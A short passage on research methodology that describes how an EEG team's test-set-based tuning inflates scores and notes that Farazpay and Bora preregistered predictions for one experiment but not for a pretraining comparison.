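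Some of the remaining bias would be easy to remove. The EEG team chose its fine-tuning settings by test performance in one of three runs, which probably raises every score a little and raises the scores of models that are sensitive to those settings the most. Researchers can also register their predictions before an experiment. Farazpay and Bora did this when they tested adding a known equation to the training loss, and they reported that the data contradicted two of their four hypotheses. They did not register predictions for the pretraining comparison.
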